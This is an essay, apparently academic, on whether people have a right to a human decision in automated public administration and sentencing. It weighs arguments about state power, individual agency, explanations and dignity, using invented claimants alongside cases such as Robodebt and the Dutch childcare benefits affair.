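The argument about power relies on institutions finding it difficult to use large numbers of officials, so it holds even if those officials are closed-minded or hard to understand. Suppose a minister wants to reassess all 400,000 disability claims before the next budget. The machine could do it overnight. At the two hours per claim assumed earlier, 500 officials would need a year. They would need salaries and offices, and they would get tired. Some would think the exercise cruel, and one might call a newspaper. The minister might settle for a smaller review or drop the idea.

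*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends this point to civilisation as a whole. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well at present, but that nothing guarantees this. People influence these systems explicitly, by voting or choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems cannot function without human work and cooperation. A state needs its citizens to earn taxable incomes, staff its offices, fight in its army and mostly obey the law without force. Kulveit and colleagues think this need may do more than elections to keep states responsive. If AI replaces people in these roles, their implicit influence fades and their explicit influence becomes easier to ignore.

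The clearest case Kulveit and colleagues give is the security apparatus. A government cannot treat its soldiers and police, or the communities they come from, too badly, because they might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individual officers can also refuse orders. Automated surveillance and weapons would weaken both limits. As a partial precedent, they cite rentier states, which live largely on income such as oil revenue, so they depend less on taxpayers and can be less responsive to them. In the scenario Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, services might even improve and elections continue while citizens lose practical influence over the state.

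On this argument, an official in Denise's office protects even people who have never claimed a benefit. The official's agency matters because a state that needs the consent of many officials can do less to everyone. Defenders of a right to a human decision could therefore accept all of Weber's account of closed bureaucracies and still want to keep human officials.

There are several reasons to doubt the broader argument, or at least its use here. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios of this kind for assuming that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose power little by little. If progress stalled, states would still need people. This is a serious point about the loss of power across a whole civilisation, but it affects Denise's office less, since existing software could replace many of the officials there.

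It is also unclear how far states treat people well because they need them. Denise has been too ill to work for some time, so the state gains little from her labour or taxes, yet it supports many people like her. Norway earns a great deal from oil and has remained a democracy, perhaps because its institutions were strong before the oil arrived. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that voters who did work and pay taxes created the benefits system, and that people still staff Norway's institutions. Nobody has seen a state that could do without its population altogether, so we cannot tell from history how such a state would behave.

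A right to a human decision would also create a weaker kind of dependence than the one Kulveit and colleagues describe. A state that employs officials only because a statute requires it can amend the statute, as Britain did with its version of Article 22 in 2025, but it cannot legislate away a real need for them. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push states towards such changes, since a state that insists on human administration may fall behind those that do not. The right would still have some value, because it might slow the change and force governments to defend it in public. But if states stay responsive because they need their officials, a legal requirement to employ them is a poor substitute for that need.

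It is also unclear whether officials would refuse. Weber thought a civil servant's honour lay in carrying out an order conscientiously even when she believed it was wrong. An official with rent to pay and a manager who counts her closed files has other reasons to comply. The cost and slowness of human labour restrain an institution even if no official objects, but refusal depends on officials being able to say no without losing their jobs.

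Huq accepts that a right to a human decision would slow the state's use of power, since purely automated decisions make each further use easy. Whether that is desirable depends on what the state is doing. Huq gives the example of a fleet of armed drones. If keeping a person involved meant fewer strikes without much harm to the war effort, the state might be obliged to do so. In a benefits office, the same requirement would delay payments to people who have nothing else to live on.

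Defenders could meet this objection by requiring a human decision only when the outcome would harm someone. The machine could approve claims, but an official would have to make every refusal. On the earlier figures, this would take 250 officials instead of 500. Approved claimants would get their money the same afternoon. The minister who wanted to cut off thousands of people would still have to find officials to do it.

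### Scattered individuals

Most existing versions of the right do not work like this, because the affected person has to demand a human decision. Huq shares the worry that machine learning will strengthen institutions that are already strong, since only governments and large companies have the data and computing power to make full use of it. But Huq thinks it would take "heroic assumptions" to believe that scattered individuals could correct the imbalance by each using a right. They depend on the institution in too many other ways. If Denise contests her refusal and wins, the office pays her but leaves the threshold unchanged.

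Huq draws on experience with criminal procedure and privacy law. Half a century of procedural rights for American criminal suspects suggests that such rights achieve little when the state can find other ways to apply pressure. In privacy law, a system that relies on each person's consent may protect hardly anyone, because people will accept a small reward today in return for a permanent loss of privacy. In both cases people had real rights and used them, but the distribution of power stayed much the same.

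Huq would rather reduce the imbalance directly, by breaking up concentrations of power or sharing the gains from pooled data. Antitrust law is the model for breaking up companies, but it is not much help against a benefits office, because splitting the office into three would hardly help Denise. The nearest equivalent might be to divide the office's powers, letting the legislature set the threshold and an independent auditor switch the system off. This would do more than individual appeals to correct a bad threshold. But it does not obviously compete with appeals, because auditors could use a sudden rise in successful appeals to work out where to look.

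People also have more power when they act together. *Automation Anxiety And a Right to Freedom from Automated Systems and AI* (Bhorat, 2023) describes how Pick n Pay, a large South African retailer, began testing self-checkout machines in 2016. The country's largest trade union federation threatened a boycott, and the company soon ended the trial. The workers succeeded because they were organised and their threat was credible. Individual shoppers choosing the staffed tills would probably not have stopped the trial.

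Bhorat proposes a broad right to freedom from automated systems, which would protect our ability to work, to know the source of what we read and watch, and to make our own decisions. It would give individuals and communities alternatives to automation or leverage against it, including human alternatives and opt-outs where machines make decisions about people. Bhorat also wants automation treated as a political issue rather than left to firms and their workers to negotiate. The proposal fits the argument about power better than an individual appeal does, because it includes communities and would give them leverage.

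The proposal is less convincing as an account of why anyone has a right to a human decision. Bhorat derives the right largely from a long history of anxiety about automation, which people have turned into claims that legal systems are beginning to recognise. Anxiety shows that people care about something, but on the interest theory a right also requires an interest strong enough to impose a duty. The three abilities also belong to different people. A rule that officials must decide disability claims protects the officials' ability to work, but an official still makes Denise's decision for her. Bhorat writes in an earlier essay, *The Right To Be Free From Automation*, that people should "sit at the apex of decisions that materially affect them". An official at the top of the process satisfies this only if "people" means people collectively, and a technocratic official would satisfy it as well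 as any other.

### Who gets the human

Individual rights may also be more useful to some people than to others. Lévesque, in *Analog Privilege* (2024), argues that wealthy and powerful people already avoid automated systems that harm everyone else. In some American child welfare systems, for example, software searches public records for signs that parents may mistreat their children. A family that relies on Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, may attract suspicion by seeking mental health care. A richer family with the same problem can pay a private therapist, whose records the software doesn't search.

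Lévesque's most detailed case is Facebook, where software moderates most posts. A programme called cross-check gave selected accounts extra human review before the company removed anything they had posted. Its members included politicians and celebrities and made up less than 0.25 percent of active users in 2020. Their posts could go through up to four levels of human review and stayed online in the meantime. When the footballer Neymar posted sexual images of someone without consent, users viewed them more than 56 million times before the company took them down. There were so few reviewers that much of the flagged material, up to 90 percent according to internal documents, never reached a person and stayed up.

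Cross-check shows that an institution free to choose may give its scarce human attention to people who can cause trouble. It does not show that the privileged would capture a legal right to opt out of machine decisions, because Cross-check was a company's favour to useful customers and the right would be open to everybody. Such a right would probably still produce a weaker version of the same pattern, because someone with savings and a lawyer in the family can find out about it and sit out the wait more easily than Denise can.

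An opt-out could also make the automated system worse for those who stay in it, because the people most able to leave are often the ones whose complaints an institution takes seriously. If doctors, journalists and civil servants all have human officials decide their claims, the office will hear less about the software's mistakes. Lévesque quotes the writer Cory Doctorow's observation that harmful technology tends to reach prisoners, migrants and children first because nobody listens when they object, and an opt-out for influential people would help to preserve that pattern.

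### Whether a reserved domain would work better

A reserved domain avoids some of these problems. If the legislature bars machines from refusing disability claims, claimants don't have to know the law, join a campaign or wait longer than their neighbours to have an official decide. The minister cannot persuade them to give up the protection in return for a faster answer. Unlike scattered appeals, the rule also restrains the office as a whole, because it covers all refusals.

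Lévesque notes that banning a harmful system also removes the advantage of people who could avoid it, and prefers this to the more controversial option of subjecting the rich to the same surveillance as the poor. Banning software that predicts which parents will mistreat their children may simply end the predictions, but banning automated benefit refusals transfers the work to officials, and inequality can return there. In Washington, DC, where human judges decide housing cases, 95 percent of landlords in those cases have lawyers and 90 percent of tenants do not, according to figures Lévesque cites. A benefit claimant who can pay for a good medical report and a persuasive representative will have an advantage with human officials too, perhaps a larger one than with software.

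A reserved domain also doesn't solve the problem that Weber and Habermas raised, since the officials may still have to apply a secret points table. It avoids Huq's complaint about individual rights only because it no longer depends on individuals, and Huq thinks it is misleading to call that kind of institutional design a right. A defender who cares mainly about restraining power can accept this and treat the rule as a state duty with no corresponding individual right.

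We can also use the argument about power to set the boundaries of the domain. It supports human decisions most strongly where the state takes something away or uses force, and could do so to many people at once. Detention, deportation, police raids and mass benefit cuts fit this description, but paying out a housing benefit does not, nor does a bank's refusal of a loan if other banks will consider the application. On this argument, the gravity of each decision matters less than how much more harm an institution could do if it no longer needed people to carry out its decisions.

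### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits affair

Two welfare scandals show what officials can and cannot prevent. In 2015 Australia's government began a scheme, soon known as Robodebt, to recover supposed overpayments of benefits going back to the 2010–11 financial year. The scheme relied heavily on "income averaging" (Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, 2023). Someone might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, A$26,000 in all, then lose the job and claim benefits. Averaging would spread that income over all 26 fortnights, at A$1,000 each, so a claimant who had truthfully reported no income while on benefits would seem to have hidden A$1,000 a fortnight and to owe the government money.

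Before Robodebt, officials treated a mismatch between tax and benefit records as a reason to make enquiries. Under Robodebt, people had to disprove a debt the system had calculated, sometimes with payslips from years before. Langford reports half a million flawed debt notices worth US$0.85 billion, or about US$1,700 each. The commission found that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal", as Prime Minister Albanese quoted in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* says the commission also found that "removing the human element" was a key factor in the harm.

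This supports the argument about power, with some qualifications. Averaging was a bad rule, and an official who divided the income by 26 would have got the same wrong answer. But officials would have needed a very long time to do it half a million times, and some would surely have noticed that the sums made no sense, which the automated rules had no way to detect. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the commission calling the rules "extremely rigid" and advising designers to put human agency at the centre of automated systems.

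Robodebt also supports Huq's doubts about individual challenges. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* reports that the scheme continued even though a tribunal repeatedly ruled against income averaging and several oversight bodies held inquiries. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview for Australia's financial regulator, records heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. The government did not announce until November 2019 that it would stop raising debts solely on the basis of income averaging. People therefore used their right to contest and won, but the scheme kept sending letters to others for about three years. Appeals seem to have done more when people combined them. Langford describes how campaigners built a website that automated complaints and helped to organise opposition.

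In the Dutch childcare allowance case, officials remained involved throughout. The tax authority paid parents the allowance and reclaimed it from those it suspected of fraud. A self-learning model scored applications for risk, and officials reviewed those with the highest scores. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the officials received no information about why an application had scored highly. Lévesque lists the system among those that fell hardest on vulnerable people, in this case non-citizens.

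The officials also applied an all-or-nothing rule. A parent who could not account for a small part of the costs might have to repay the whole allowance, sometimes tens of thousands of euros. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld this reading of the law until October 2019. In its December 2020 report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, a parliamentary committee concluded that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It held ministers, parliament and the courts responsible as well as the tax authority, and the government resigned the following month. The affair had harmed tens of thousands of parents. The tax authority still held records of about 1.4 million people's second nationality in 2018, and in 2021 the Dutch data protection authority fined it €2.75 million for its unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data.

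Two scandals in different countries cannot show how much difference officials make on average, and people who study scandals do not see the schemes that officials quietly stopped. But the Dutch case does show that putting a person in the process is not enough. Officials handled the files and judges heard the appeals, and for years most of them enforced a rule that ruined families over minor errors. A reserved domain would have changed little, since people were already making the decisions. To protect the parents, officials would have needed the authority to reduce grossly disproportionate repayments, and enough job security to use it when their managers wanted the money back.

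## Does a human decision protect the agency of the person it affects?

A tax office is less dangerous to everyone when an official has the authority to reduce a ruinous repayment. Each parent also has a more personal interest in how the office decides, because she has to run her household around the result and has information about her case that the office lacks.

A refusal limits what Denise can do whether a person or a machine makes it, so a human decision can protect her agency only through what the procedure lets her do. She may need to supply facts the office lacks, give reasons, challenge the result, and know the rules well enough to plan. Some of these may require a human decision-maker, while others might require only a procedure that is open to correction.

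### Planning around the rules

Suppose Denise's sister offers her two mornings a week at the till of a café. Before she accepts, Denise needs to know whether the office will treat the work as proof that she is fit for work. If a published rule allows claimants eight hours of work a week, she can tell whether the job is allowed. She is safer if a machine applies the rule exactly than if an official has discretion, because she can't tell in advance which official will get her file or what he thinks of people who work while claiming.

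A secret machine-learning score would help Denise plan no better than the official would. The two mornings might lower her score a lot or not at all, and the effect might change when the contractor retrains the system on new cases. The office could let claimants test how a possible change in their lives would affect their score, although this would also help people who want to cheat. Adding an official who sees the score would leave Denise guessing about both the score and the official. Her interest in planning gives her a claim to public and fairly stable rules, but hardly any claim to a human decision.

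### Catherine Taylor's record

Knowing the rules does not help someone whose file describes another person. Huq takes the best-known example from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. Catherine Taylor, who lived in Arkansas, applied for federal housing assistance and failed an automated background check that had confused her with someone else. The mistake was discovered only because "one conscientious human being" looked into the result.

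Rubel, Castro and Pham give a fuller account in *What We Informationally Owe Each Other*. Taylor had already lost a job at the Red Cross because a report from a company called ChoicePoint listed a charge of intending to make and sell methamphetamine. She had no criminal history, and the charge was against a Catherine Taylor in Illinois. ChoicePoint held an address, a Social Security number and a credit report that would have distinguished the two women, but its "instant" product did not use them. The housing check, from a company called Tenant Tracker, was worse because it added charges against a Chantel Taylor in Florida. At least ten companies besides ChoicePoint were giving out false reports about her.

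Taylor did need a human being that day, but the official worked out only that the woman in the records was not the woman applying. A check that matched Social Security numbers would have done this for every applicant, including those whose officials were in a hurry.

People also helped to keep the false records in circulation. ChoicePoint told Taylor that it could not alter its sources, so its next instant report would list the same charge. Another company, PublicData.com, had a policy of not changing records when someone pointed out a mistake, and it refused to change hers. Talking to its staff could not help Taylor while that policy stood. The housing official helped her because he or she was willing to look and able to act on what turned up.

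### What the Arroyos could not find out

Rubel and colleagues use Taylor's case to work out what information people can claim about the systems that judge them. They distinguish two kinds of agency. Practical agency is the ability to act effectively on one's own values, as Taylor was trying to do when she applied for work and a home. On their account, someone has a claim to information about a decision system when four conditions hold:

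- the information would help her to act on her values;
- the system has restricted her ability to do so;
- its effects weigh heavily on an important part of her life;
- knowing about the system would let her correct those effects or soften them.

The claim is stronger if the system makes errors and purports to judge her on things for which she is responsible, such as crimes. A companion principle also gives her a claim to correct any false information that goes into the system. Other considerations can override these claims, but Rubel and colleagues say little about when. This omission matters if an office objects that openness would help fraudsters.

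Cognitive agency is the ability to make up one's own mind about what is happening in one's life. It can support a claim to information even when the person can no longer act on it. In July 2015 an accident left Mikhail Arroyo unable to speak, walk or care for himself. His mother, Carmen, wanted him to move into her apartment, and the manager of her building had him screened with a product called CrimSAFE. It reported a disqualifying criminal record but didn't give the date, nature or outcome of any charge, and the manager turned him away. He had never been convicted of a crime. His mother learned the reason too late to do anything useful with it. Rubel and colleagues argue that she still had a claim to know. They compare her to someone who is told a kind lie, which may not change what that person does but stops them from understanding their own situation.

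In the Arroyos' case, a human manager made the final decision without knowing what the charge was or considering whether a man in Mikhail's condition could commit a crime. A right to have a person decide would not have helped the family if a manager could satisfy it by accepting a one-line result. If Carmen Arroyo had been given the details, she could have shown that the charge had not led to a conviction.

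None of the principles requires a human decision-maker. A machine would satisfy them if it showed Taylor her file, accepted proof of who she was and sent out a new report. The Arroyos' case is harder. Suppose Mikhail really had committed a crime years before his accident. His mother would have had no false information to correct, but she could have said that he was no danger to anyone now. Whoever wrote the rule may never have considered that reason for an exception.

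### Giving reasons

Huq doubts that an opportunity to give reasons is worth much where governments use algorithms. The law often lists the relevant facts in advance. A driver who was doing 60 where the limit is 50 cannot usefully explain that the road was empty. If the law on disability benefits works in the same way, Denise's further reasons are irrelevant whoever hears them. Where the law is vaguer, Huq thinks thousands of similar decisions may produce sub-rules that cover nearly everything people are likely to say. And if the system does ignore something relevant, the best response is to improve it. In Denise's case, the office should add a box to the form for symptoms that vary from day to day.

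The office should add the missing box to its form, but somebody first has to find out that it is missing. The designers did not think of it, but Denise knows about the omission because she lives with the symptoms. Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) argue in *Recommendations for Government Development and Use of Advanced Automated Systems* that letting people challenge decisions is a valuable way to discover systemic errors. Huq accepts that individual reviews might serve this purpose alongside audits. The next claimant may well have a different problem that the new form misses, so the office will still need people who can tell it things it did not ask about.

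Some lawyers and philosophers value taking part in a decision even when doing so cannot change the outcome. Huq finds little support for this view in American law. The most promising example is the right of criminal defendants to represent themselves, even if a lawyer would do better. But the same constitutional guarantee lets defendants choose a lawyer, as they usually do, so Huq concludes that the law protects their choice of who acts for them and not personal involvement. Legislatures can also change millions of lives without giving anybody an individual hearing.

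Huq treats the law as only a rough guide to what matters morally. Choosing a representative is itself an exercise of agency, and the lawyer also needs someone to address. Huq does not find compelling the view that the law can claim a citizen's allegiance only if she takes part as an equal, but admits to having no complete answer to it. If that view is right, it supports hearings in general, but it is less clear that it supports human decisions in a benefits office, where a claimant may not feel like an equal when she has to discuss her bladder with a stranger who is filling in a checklist.

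### Reasons that people receive

Denise might care more about getting reasons than giving them. Huq replies that human decisions are opaque too. A defendant with no legal training may find a criminal court as baffling as an algorithm. Police officers who stop people in the street typically give no explicit justification, and neither does the US Supreme Court when it declines to hear a case. Verfassungsblog (2025) similarly criticises EU technology law for assuming that people deserve trust while machines are unknowable.

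Denise can ask an official a further question, but he may answer honestly and still be wrong about why he decided as he did. He may give the reason that sounds best for a decision he made because her story irritated him. Explanations of machine decisions can also sound right and be wrong. Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, distinguish faithful explanations, which reveal how a system reached its output, from ones that are only plausible. Faithful explanations are hard to produce for large neural networks. If Denise's letter gives her walking distance as the deciding factor when the score depended on her lack of hospital admissions, she will spend weeks collecting the wrong evidence.

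Metikoš and van Domselaar report that the EU Court of Justice ruled in 2025 that the main purpose of the right to an explanation is to let people contest automated decisions. For that purpose, a false explanation is worse than none. Officials have no general advantage over software in giving explanations that help people contest decisions. An explanation that Denise can check against her file is better than one she has to take on trust, and simple software can sometimes produce a checkable explanation more easily than a person can.

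### One case and the whole system

Huq's most important objection is that we should ask whether the system that classified Catherine Taylor was flawed, not whether it made a mistake in her case. Every system makes mistakes. Criminal courts, for example, convict on proof beyond reasonable doubt, which means that society accepts some wrongful convictions in advance. Reviewing cases one by one uses money that could pay for testing the software, and may delay repairs by making a bad system tolerable. It also attracts appeals from people who were correctly refused, whom Huq calls the Elizabeth Taylors, and reviewers cannot always tell them from the Catherines, who were wrongly refused. Whether such reviews raise or lower the total number of errors is an empirical question.

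Taylor has a complaint under Huq's own test, because a company that matches people by name when it has a Social Security number is running a flawed system. But the test leaves out part of what went wrong. Accepting a certain rate of mistakes before anyone knows who will suffer them is different from keeping a particular mistake after the victim has pointed it out. Criminal courts, for example, accept some risk of wrongful conviction and still hear appeals. Even a screening company with an excellent overall record would wrong Taylor if it kept calling her a drug dealer after she had proved that she was someone else.

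American proposals for regulating AI have concentrated on governing whole systems in advance. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue for adding an individual right to contest decisions, modelled on due process. According to Metikoš and van Domselaar, Kaminski and Urban consider contesting a decision without an explanation a "meaningless endeavor", so the right has to include access to reasons. An audit of the whole system can show that a check misidentifies one applicant in two hundred, but the housing office would still not know that Taylor is one of them.

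Taylor's interest in correcting the record is strong enough to give the company a duty to correct it, because she may lose her home and the correction costs the company little. This is a good argument for a right to contest, but a weaker one for having a person conduct the review. Taylor needed a reviewer that did not simply repeat the disputed result, and a second program with better records could have met that need. Denise needs someone or something that can judge how her bad days affect her ability to work.

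### Being treated as an individual

Huq finds the common complaint too simple that a machine judges people by what others have done, because good human judgment also relies on generalisations, and a machine can take in detailed evidence about one person. But Huq thinks the complaint has some force when a decision-maker uses statistics to establish what someone did, rather than to predict what she will do.

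Huq explains the difference with an example adapted from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop shows a blue screen nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out, believes the screen is blue because it usually is. A friend who walks past the laptop believes the screen is blue because she sees that it is. Both have good grounds, but only the friend's belief depends on the actual colour. If the screen had been green, she would have believed it was green, while the owner would still have believed it was blue.

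Huq sees no obvious objection to using evidence like the owner's for predictions. Governments require seat belts and school vaccinations because of what happens across a population, and Huq asks why they could not make bail decisions the same way. When the state punishes people for past acts, however, it wants to deter them, and it cannot do that with evidence that would have been the same whatever they had done. Huq does not think this yields a general right to a human decision, because most public uses of machine learning are predictions and the interest in deterrence belongs to the state.

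The distinction explains what was wrong with Taylor's background check better than a complaint about generalisation does. The report was presented as a statement of fact about her past. But it was based on matching names, so it would have listed the Illinois charge however she had behaved. This matters to Taylor as well as to the state. Evidence that deters people also gives them some control, because they can avoid the penalty by behaving well, but Taylor could not have kept the charge off her report that way.

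Huq therefore seems to accept statistical predictions a little too readily. If a court detains a man before trial because of a software prediction based on his age and neighbourhood, he could have done nothing to avoid it, and calling the judgment a prediction does not give him any control. He has a reason to want the court to rely on things he has done. A judge who detains young men from that neighbourhood on instinct gives him no more control than the software does, so his interest supports a rule about evidence that applies to judges as well as software.

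### Whether people feel heard

In two experiments reported in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), legal scholars Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found that people considered proceedings before a human judge fairer than those before an AI judge. The gap narrowed when the AI gave the litigant a hearing or reached a decision that was easier to interpret. People seemed to favour the human judge mainly because they believed humans are more accurate and thorough, rather than because they doubted that the litigant had a chance to speak. If so, they largely wanted a human judge because they expected better results, and this preference could fade as people came to think machines more reliable.

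Woodruff, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *A cold, technical decision-maker*, held five three-hour workshops in Finland, Germany, Britain and the United States, with twelve people in each. Participants discussed imaginary organisations that were considering using AI to diagnose strokes, screen job applicants, score borrowers or help the police. They expected AI to follow rigid criteria and do mechanical tasks well, but thought it largely incapable of subjective or morally complex judgments. They valued human decision-makers' ability to go beyond the formal criteria and work flexibly around the system, which Woodruff and colleagues call "negotiability". Better results from AI would not so easily satisfy this preference.

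Carmen Arroyo would have wanted this from the manager if her son really had had a record. But sixty people discussing invented cases can show only that some people care about negotiability, not how many do or how much accuracy they would give up for it. Negotiability also benefits people unequally, because the claimants who are good at persuading officials may not be the ones who most need the money.

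Huq mentions research associated with the psychologist Tom Tyler that links the chance to be heard by an official to greater compliance with the law, though other researchers have recently challenged that evidence. Huq also suspects that our wish for a human listener is a passing habit, and that what strikes us as dehumanising will seem mundane to our children. That may be right, but people can also get used to losing something valuable. In any case, feeling heard is poor evidence of agency. A sympathetic official may send Denise home happier without having read her medical report, and a curt one may still pay her.

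### Systems that answer back

Chen, Woodruff and their colleagues did their research before most people had argued with a chatbot. Much of the older case for human decisions assumed that a machine could not respond to what people told it. The European Commission had this worry about the "data shadow" in 1990, and Huq begins the discussion of reason-giving with the idea that automated decisions seem impermeable to human reasons. A language model can respond to such reasons. It can prompt Denise to describe what happens on a bad day, read the letter from her neurologist, detect that the form has no place for either, and revise its assessment.

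On the earlier figures, the office refuses 200,000 claimants a year, and 50 officials could review only the 40,000 who contest the result. A conversational system could talk to all 200,000 on the afternoon they are refused, in their own languages and for as long as they liked. If Denise would otherwise wait eight months for an official, the system may well do more for her agency. The argument for a right to a human decision is now much weaker than it was in 2020 if it rests only on her need to supply facts and give reasons.

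Much depends on how the office connects the conversation to the decision. If the chatbot can't change the score, Denise gains nothing by talking to it, however friendly it is. It may also give her a plausible but unfaithful explanation of how the scoring system produced her result. If the chatbot can change the result, people will find out which phrases change its results and share them. The office will then restrict the changes it can make, and Denise may face a closed rule again, only applied more politely.

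The reviewing system also lacks independence, because the office writes the instructions for both the system that refuses Denise and the one that hears her objection. A minister who thinks that too many objections succeed could have those instructions changed for every claimant at once, which is harder to do with human officials. If an outside body controlled the reviewing system, claimants would have much of the protection that human reviewers provide. Denise's need for a human reviewer therefore depends partly on whether anyone else can stop the office from deciding appeals against its own decisions.

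### Before, after and above the loop

Adams-Prassl concludes that the general right has failed and has worked out what might replace it mainly for the workplace, where employers increasingly use software to hire people, assign their shifts, rate their performance and dismiss them. Adams-Prassl's outline, *Should we ban automated decisions?* (2025), argues that no single rule can suit consumer finance, health care, public services and employment. A detailed blueprint that Adams-Prassl published with four colleagues in 2023 places people at several points around the automated process.

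Before the process starts, employers would have to inform and consult workers' representatives about the design, configuration and use of the software. *Regulating AI at Work* (Adams-Prassl, 2026) gives the example of the British telecommunications company BT, which built a system to allocate repair jobs with help from the workers whose work it would organise. The system matched people to jobs more accurately and saved money, and the workers kept a say in their schedules and could respond to unforeseen events. Denise would have gained something similar if claimants with fluctuating conditions had helped write the form.

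Under the blueprint, after a decision, a worker could get a written explanation, contest the decision, discuss the facts with "a competent authorised human", obtain a human review, and have a mistake put right. The employer would assess each year how its systems affect pay, hours, safety and other working conditions, consult workers' representatives about the risks, and publish the results with confidential details removed. Representatives could also bring collective claims, because a single worker is unlikely to have enough data to see that a system treats a whole group badly. An employer can also settle with one worker without fixing the software.

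Besides the review, which is a right to contest, the blueprint creates a small reserved domain by forbidding automated dismissal. Adams-Prassl and colleagues single out dismissal because it is uniquely harmful and employment law already has to identify when it happens. They keep the ban narrow because people who have to approve a large share of all decisions will probably approve them without looking. The EU has adopted a similar rule for gig workers, requiring a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account.

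The scheme fits Denise less well than it fits an employee. Many workers have a union or a works council that can demand to see the software. Disability claimants have charities and a few determined campaigners, who cannot put pressure on the office by threatening to stop work. Being consulted also does not let claimants veto a system, and an office that assesses its own system has an interest in a favourable result. A legislature that wanted to copy the scheme for public benefits would have to decide who speaks for claimants and pay for their expert advice.

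It would also have to decide whether the authorised person whom claimants can talk to must be a human being. Adams-Prassl and colleagues want a human partly for flexibility and empathy, which a good conversational system might imitate well enough for most purposes. They also argue that the law holds people to account for how they use an employer's powers, and that it is harder to tell who is accountable once those powers pass to a vendor's software. This second reason also applies to the benefits office. Denise would want to speak to someone who can pay her this week, who has to answer for it if he doesn't, and who can tell the contractor that the form needs a box for the days when she can't hold a pan.

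## Is it wrong to be judged by a machine that judges well?

Suppose a machine decides Denise's claim and gives her everything she could want from a human official. It is right as often as a good official would be. It takes her neurologist's letter into account, explains its refusal truthfully and in plain words, and can correct a mistake this week. An outside body controls its instructions. If she still has a complaint, it must be that a machine judged her at all.

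Most people who defend this complaint have courts in mind, so the second invented case is about sentencing. Denise's cousin Carl has admitted a burglary for which the law allows between one and six years in prison. A sentencing machine gives him three years, as a good judge would have. Górski, in *Why a Human Court*, notes that for centuries justice has been administered by people as well as concerning them. But custom alone does not show what Carl has lost, and until recently nobody had to explain it because all judges were human.

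### Someone to bear the weight

*Bearing the Moral Weight* answers that nobody has shown Carl recognition respect. The term comes from the philosopher Stephen Darwall, who in 1977 distinguished the respect that people are due simply as persons from the admiration they earn by their merits. A judge may think very little of Carl and still owe him the first kind. The argument runs:

1. People owe one another recognition respect.
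2. When a decision cuts to the core of someone's life, this respect requires somebody to bear its moral weight, which means adopting the judgment as one's own, for this person, aware of what it will do to that life.
3. A machine cannot do this.
4. A machine that makes such a decision therefore leaves the person without the respect they are due, even if the decision is correct.

The second premise requires more than accountability. Philosophers who write about "responsibility gaps" mostly ask whom to blame when a machine gets something wrong, but nothing is wrong with Carl's sentence. Yet no person found it a serious matter to take three years of his life. We would worry about a judge who felt nothing when making such decisions. On this view, the duty is strongest where people already stand in a relationship that creates it, as a judge does to a defendant, a doctor to a patient and citizens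 to one another. A clerk who reads out the machine's sentence only reports it. A court that sent every defendant to the same unbiased machine would treat them all alike, but no person would have recognised any of them as an equal.

One could object that the third premise assumes the conclusion. *Bearing the Moral Weight* grants that many AI systems are agents in a thin sense, because they pursue goals and respond to their surroundings, but denies that they have the self-consciousness, emotion and vulnerability that taking moral responsibility requires. It adds that even a system that could take moral responsibility would not stand in the relationships that people have with each other, so we would still have to ask whether we may pass our duties on to it. The argument therefore does not depend entirely on predicting what machines will be like.

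The second premise is the harder problem, because officials often do not bear the weight either. An official who spends two hours on each claim decides 800 a year, and she cannot feel the gravity of every one. If bearing the weight is a feeling, a right to a human decision cannot deliver it, for much the same reason that nobody can have a right to be loved. If it means taking responsibility, an official could read the machine's proposal, think it over and adopt it as her own, which would leave most of the work to the machine. According to the article, people in that position would probably not disagree with the machine often. Experiments can test this claim about behaviour, but it does not show that sincere agreement would be disrespectful.

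### Dignity, hurry and habit

Huq objects more generally that words such as "dignity" add nothing to such arguments until a fuller theory gives them content. One survey found that US Supreme Court justices had used the word in five senses, including the status of an institution, equality, liberty and personal integrity. Huq mentions two such theories. Martha Nussbaum ties dignity to the capabilities a person needs to live well, and Jeremy Waldron ties it to the rejection of certain kinds of social rank. Huq does not think either obviously applies to algorithms.

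*Bearing the Moral Weight* only partly meets this demand. It explains what recognition respect is and what would count as giving it, which many appeals to dignity don't do. But it also draws on Nussbaum and deliberately uses a broad conception of dignity, so that the word can cover many related concerns. This makes it hard to tell which decisions require a human. The article suggests those about liberty, health and relationships, and leaves the exact boundary to public debate. Carl's sentence is clearly one of these decisions. Denise's claim concerns her income, so it probably counts only because her income depends on her health.

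Huq also doubts that a human decision shows more respect in practice. Where officials handle cases in bulk, a claimant may have to listen as a powerful stranger goes through her failings and ranks her in a few minutes, perhaps in front of other people. The stranger may simply dislike her. A machine has no opinion of her, and its judgment may do less damage to some people's self-respect. Defenders can reply that a contemptuous official also fails to give recognition respect, so the example is a reason to improve officials. That is fair, but Denise could still reasonably choose a machine that cannot respect her but will not insult her over an official who might do either.

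Huq suspects that our children will find machine decisions mundane. The last section treated this as a point about feeling heard, but it is a stronger objection here. If a machine's decision is disrespectful because of what it expresses, its meaning may depend on custom. Nobody feels slighted when a cash machine hands over the money that a bank clerk once counted out. Defenders of the right therefore need to identify a part of the wrong that does not depend on what people are used to, and their best candidate is the breach of a duty the official already has. If Carl's judge owes him her own judgment and passes the file to a machine, she has failed him even if he expected nothing better. But the legislature could abolish her role and give the decision to a machine by law. Defenders would then have to appeal to what citizens in general owe each other, and those duties are much less definite.

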